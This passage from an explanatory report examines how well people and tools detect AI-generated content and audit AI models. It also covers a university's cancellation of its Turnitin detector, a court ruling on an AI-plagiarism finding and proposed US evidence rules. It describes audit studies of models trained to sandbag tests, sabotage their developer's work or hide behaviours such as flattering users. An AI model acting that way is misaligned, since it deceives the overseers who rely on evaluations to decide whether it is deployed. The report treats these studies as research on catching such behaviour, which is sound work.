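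An auditor who flags every model will catch every planted problem, so an auditing exercise also needs clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three clean models and two that deliberately underperformed on tests. A human team spent up to 160 person-hours on the five. It caught one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. It missed the other underperforming model, Cedar, and wrote that it was confident Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

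The team then had up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, which can bring out hidden abilities. This time the team caught Cedar and cleared one of the clean models, but it lost confidence in its earlier correct verdict on the other underperforming model. Retraining sometimes improved the clean models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a much better result at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. One researcher, who does similar audits of Anthropic's real models, then had two hours to review the evidence and classified all five models correctly.

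| Exercise | Auditor | Planted problems found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, without retraining | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| December 2025, with retraining | Same human team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| January 2026 | Researcher with an automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| January 2026 | The agent alone | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
| February 2026, chat only | Automated agent | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
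| February 2026, best extra tool | Automated agent | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |

The difference between the December and January results doesn't show that Anthropic's auditor was better. In December, the opposing team tried hard to mislead the auditors, while nobody had trained the January saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The samples are also tiny. Zero false alarms on two clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

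The February 2026 results come from Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Their agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too, so the 58% success rate doesn't show how often its guesses were correct. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest.

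Checking a specific suspicion seems much easier than an open-ended search. When Anthropic told another agent which behaviour to look for, the tests it built distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. However, an auditor of a real model often doesn't know what to look for.

### When a combination beats its better member

In their face study, Phillips and colleagues also averaged ratings that people and algorithms had made separately. One face examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners combined. Because people didn't see any other ratings before making their own, this method avoids the bias that a classifier's score can cause.

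Averaging doesn't always help, and some simple mathematics shows when it will. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for AI and human items. Let d be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, so that a larger d means a better detector. If the better detector has a gap of d₁, the weaker one has d₂, and their random errors have a correlation of r, the average of their standardised scores has a gap of

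d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r))

This is larger than d₁ only if

d₂ / d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

If their errors are independent (r = 0), the weaker detector's gap must be at least 41% as large as the better one's. The table gives the equivalent accuracies when each detector's threshold makes its two error rates equal.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy the weaker detector must exceed if the better one is right 90% of the time |
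|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 87% |

A mediocre partner whose mistakes are different can therefore help more than an accurate one that makes the same mistakes. But a partner near chance lowers accuracy. For example, the face classifier in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study was right 97% of the time, and on these assumptions, averaging its scores equally with a typical student's would reduce that to about 91%. Giving the classifier more weight would limit the drop, but researchers need labelled items to choose the weights, and the right weights may change when a new generator appears.

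Another way to combine a person and a classifier is to check whether they agree. In Rettinger and colleagues' test, the investigator and FaceOnLive agreed on 77% of the images, and 97% of those shared judgments were correct. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% of the time. Always siding with the investigator gives an overall accuracy of 0.77 × 0.97 + 0.23 × 0.83, or 94%, the same as the investigator achieved alone.

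The classifier's verdicts therefore did not improve accuracy under that rule, but they did show which images were worth checking again. The investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed on 23% of images, and these contained most of the investigator's errors that FaceOnLive could have helped correct. If a second investigator settled 95% of those disagreements correctly, overall accuracy would rise to about 97%. This check would still miss errors on which the first investigator and FaceOnLive agreed.

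In the January 2026 audit, the agent generated far more conversations than anyone could read in two hours, and it almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. However, it missed two of the three saboteurs in its overall reports because this evidence got lost among thousands of other odd responses. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

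This is good evidence that the person improved on the agent, since both worked on the same five models. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test a person without the agent, so we can't tell from this result how much the agent added. A fuller experiment would test auditors alone, agents alone and auditors with agents on the same models, including enough clean ones to measure false alarms.

### Explanations and repeatability

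A person can explain a verdict, and others can check some of the reasons. If a reader suspects an article because its quotations sound invented, an editor can contact the people quoted, but there is little to check if the reader's reason is that the article uses "crucial" too often. When experienced users in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged human articles, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the author had used words such as "delve" or "crucial".

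Explanations can also reveal a bad rule, as Annotator 3's comments about informal language did, but they don't show that an annotator is accurate. The inexperienced annotators also wrote explanations, often citing "fancy" words or a neutral tone as signs of AI.

Like human experts, the newest language models can explain their verdicts and quote supporting passages, but the reasons they give may not be what decided the verdict. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because a date in it came before chatbots. Yet redating the texts to 2026 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on who wrote the words, no more than a rerun did. A teacher who quoted the model's argument about dates to a disciplinary panel could be giving a reason that had no effect on the verdict.

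Trained classifiers usually offer little beyond a score, but they are still more consistent than people. The human studies here didn't measure how consistent people were. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that their students rated each item only once, so some of the differences between students could be due to inconsistency rather than skill. Repeating a few items in each session would have measured this with little extra work.

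Repetition is especially useful in auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models, or 896 times for each set of tools, each time with no memory of earlier attempts. Human auditors can't repeat an audit this way, because they know the answer after one attempt. To measure a human success rate as precisely, researchers would need hundreds of new auditors or hundreds of new models.

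## What a detector's verdict proves about one case

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays could be wrong about a third of the students it flags, or about hardly any. To judge one case, a disciplinary panel also has to know how common AI use is among similar students, whether the 1% rate holds for this kind of essay and writer, and what other evidence exists.

### From an error rate to one student

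Suppose the detector flags 90% of AI essays and 1% of human-written ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 90. On a course where 30% of students hand in AI essays, a flag is about 97% likely to be right. In a tutoring programme where students write mostly under supervision, the share might be 2%, and a flag would then be about 65% likely to be right. One student can belong to both groups, and statistics alone can't determine which group's rate the panel should use. Most universities don't have reliable figures for either group.

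A high base rate is also awkward as evidence. It counts classmates' behaviour against a student, who has no way to answer it.

The 1% false positive rate is also an average. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of essays by people who write like this student, the likelihood ratio falls to 18, and at a base rate of 10%, the chance that the flag is right drops from 91% to 67%. A panel can check this by running the same detector on work the student wrote under supervision. A flag on an exam essay would be strong evidence that the detector tends to wrongly flag this student's writing. Five exam essays without a flag would be much less informative, because even a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of the student's work would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the five.

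### How drafts change the odds

A document's version history can show an essay growing over several hours, with false starts and corrections. As an invented example, suppose 80% of honest students could produce a convincing history, and 10% of those who handed in an AI essay could. A convincing history would then divide the odds of AI use by 8 (0.8 / 0.1), and failing to produce one would multiply them by 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2).

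| Evidence | Chance of AI use if the detector wrongly flags 1% of similar writers' essays | Chance of AI use if it wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 91% | 67% |
| Flag and a convincing draft history | 56% | 20% |
| Flag and no draft history | 98% | 90% |

The bottom row holds only if honest students usually have a draft history. If only half of them do, perhaps because their software doesn't save one, a missing history multiplies the odds by only 1.8. A university can make drafts more useful by telling students in advance to keep them. But the 10% may rise once students know that panels ask for drafts. A record of the typing also doesn't show where the ideas came from.

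### Washington State University's figures

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. Vice provost Bill Davis (2026) explained the decision in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. He reported that the university had run the detector on 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024, and calculated that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly.

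Davis estimated the 1,485 errors by multiplying the university's number of assessments by 1%, the lower end of the 1–2% false-positive rate that he attributed to Turnitin, citing a law library's guide. His estimate assumes that humans wrote every assessment. If AI wrote a fifth of them, the same rate gives about 1,190 false positives.

The memo also leaves out how many assessments the detector flagged in total, which we need to know to work out how likely a flag was to be correct. About half the flags were wrong if it flagged 3,000 assessments, and about a tenth if it flagged 15,000. Either way, more than a thousand false flags in one term is a serious problem if each can start a misconduct case, and Davis was right to consider the absolute number.

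His other figure comes from the university's hearing boards. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of their cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector's output without any other evidence. The university's rules already barred finding a student responsible based on a detector alone, so the figure measures how often accusers brought cases that could not succeed under those rules. It doesn't show that a third of the accused students were innocent, since some of those students may have used AI. It also doesn't show that the detector was right in the other 67% of cases.

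Davis added that human experts can have false-positive rates of 4% or more, "even higher than Turnitin", and linked to Russell and colleagues' study. He was comparing a rate measured for individual freelancers reading news articles with the rate Turnitin claims for student work. His conclusion that suspicion isn't enough for a finding is still sound, because a teacher who suspects an essay is usually one person whose accuracy nobody has tested.

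### The Adelphi ruling

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay at 100%, and according to Newsday, Oelze also wrote that it didn't sound like Newby or any college student. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The university found him responsible, sent him to a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

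The 100% was apparently the percentage of the submission that the detector considered AI-written, not a probability. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) describes Turnitin's score this way.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. In weighing the evidence, the judge relied mainly on an email in which Oelze told Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged Newby to contest the finding. She held that the email undermined the accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also criticised the university for not considering the two contrary detector results, although its code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information.

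The procedural faults were clearer. The university hadn't let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, though its code promised he could. The official who issued the finding also decided the appeal, so the right to appeal meant little. The email reads more like surprise at this procedure than a withdrawal of the accusation.

Marber, the judge in Orion Newby's suit against Adelphi, did not find that he hadn't used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that she did. She also didn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy. New York courts review a private university's discipline only for whether it was arbitrary or broke the university's own rules. Another university could therefore rely on the same detector, follow its own rules and win.

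The two contrary results deserved consideration, but they may have been weak evidence. If a detector misses 40% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a "human" verdict divides the odds of AI use by only about 2.5. A student can also try several detectors and submit only the favourable results, so a panel should ask for the results from every detector the student tried.

Newsday reported that Adelphi defended Oelze's judgement by citing his ten years as a full-time professor and the thousands of papers he had graded. Like a forensic examiner's experience, his doesn't show how often he is wrong.

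### How US courts test expert evidence

University panels don't have to follow the rules of evidence that apply in court. In federal courts, the main test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that made judges responsible for keeping unreliable scientific testimony from juries. The Court suggested asking whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. It set no maximum error rate. In 1999, the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience.

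Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the requirements. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last two requirements correspond closely to PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied. Good laboratory results for a deepfake classifier therefore wouldn't be enough to support a verdict on a compressed clip from a messaging app.

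Courts have applied the rule less strictly than it is written. Federal judges kept admitting firearms and bite-mark testimony after 1993, even though the error rates were unknown or poor.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it might not cover a program's answer that a technician prints out and a party presents without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output. It would presumably cover an AI detector's score, since the current draft's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions.

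The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee revised the proposal after reading the comments. The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate. According to the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it.

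Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. An opponent can't cross-examine a program, so an early check on its reliability matters more. Critics think the rule is premature. One witness searched the case law and found no example of a generative AI's conclusions being offered without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). That search doesn't settle whether the rule is premature, because facial recognition and most detectors aren't generative AI.

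A more serious objection is that a rule meant to keep out weak evidence could let it in without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the published version would probably encourage unreliable evidence and that its term "machine-generated" covered too much. The revised draft partly addresses these concerns by using the term "artificial intelligence" and presuming that an expert is necessary. Other commenters wanted an expert in every case. Validation studies can establish an error rate without an expert, but a jury would probably still need someone to explain whether the studies apply to the disputed item.

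### Draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. A recording that may be an undisclosed deepfake raises a question of authenticity, which falls under Rule 901. That rule requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the recording is what the party offering it claims. A witness who recognises the voice can usually provide that evidence.

Under draft Rule 901(c), someone who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a convincing fake can fool the witness too.

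The first step discourages lawyers from calling every damaging video a deepfake, but it could also defeat someone who is telling the truth about a very good fake. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee in October that she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a related criticism, that the evidence rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't.

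A detector's verdict may not help much at either step. If 10% of challenged videos are fake, Hive's error rates in Lin and colleagues' test imply that a flag raises the chance that a video is fake to about 29%, and a clean result lowers it only to about 7%. These figures are rough because the test included only 32 genuine videos.

Provenance could be more useful. Brinsa lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a challenge. Most concern the file's history rather than its appearance, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. How much each should change the odds that a file is fake depends on how often genuine files have the same defect. For example, messaging apps routinely strip metadata, so its absence from a forwarded video is weak evidence of fakery.

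The main argument against adopting the rule now is that few courts have needed it. Brinsa reports that in a January 2026 survey with 931 responses from federal judges, 15 had seen a party challenge an item as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to a federal indictment, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant. However, nobody has shown that AI made that material, and the draft rule covers only fabrication by generative AI.

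In May 2026, the committee put off both proposals. It decided Rule 901(c) wasn't warranted for now, but kept working on the text so it would be ready if needed. It declined to release the revised Rule 707 for new comments and planned to consult technical experts on both in the autumn. The panel on deepfakes took place on 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

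### Triage and prevalence

A detector that can't support an accusation may still be useful for deciding what to check. Faculty at Washington State argued this after the university cancelled Turnitin's AI detection. According to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some had used Turnitin's flags as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. They objected that Davis had justified the cancellation largely by citing a use that the university already prohibited.

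They have a point, but by Davis's own figures, a third of the AI cases before the hearing boards failed because they rested on a detector alone, despite the prohibition. Triage works only if the later check can clear people and those doing it don't treat the flag as proof. A university should therefore measure how often the detector flags students who wrote their own essays and how often the later check clears them. Triage is easier to justify when reviewers are checking an AI model's most suspicious outputs, because a false alarm mainly wastes their time.

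Estimating prevalence, the share of essays that AI wrote, doesn't require a correct verdict on any particular essay. If the error rates are known, researchers can correct for them:

share written by AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays, wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and flags 26% of a large collection. The estimated share of AI essays in the collection is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. That estimate is correct for the collection as a whole, but about 31% of the flagged essays were written by humans, so nobody should discipline a student because of a single flag.

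The answer is correct only if the detector's error rates hold for that collection. If the false-positive rate is actually 15%, the answer is about 15%, and if the detector catches only 60% of AI essays, it is 32%. Detection rates vary with how people prompt their chatbots, which is why Traynor doubted that current tools could measure AI use in academic writing.

| Use | What a mistake can do | What validation it needs |
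|---|---|---|
| Estimating prevalence | Distort a statistic | Both error rates, on a representative sample of the same kind of material |
| Triage | Waste a reviewer's time or let an AI item through | Detection and false-positive rates on local material, and a test of whether the later check corrects false flags |
| Disciplinary finding | Punish an innocent student | A false-positive rate for similar writers and assignments, with an upper bound low enough for the penalty, and a test of the whole decision process |
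| Evidence at trial | Help convict an innocent person or exclude a genuine recording | Independent tests of the same version on similar files, and proof that the operator used it properly in this case |
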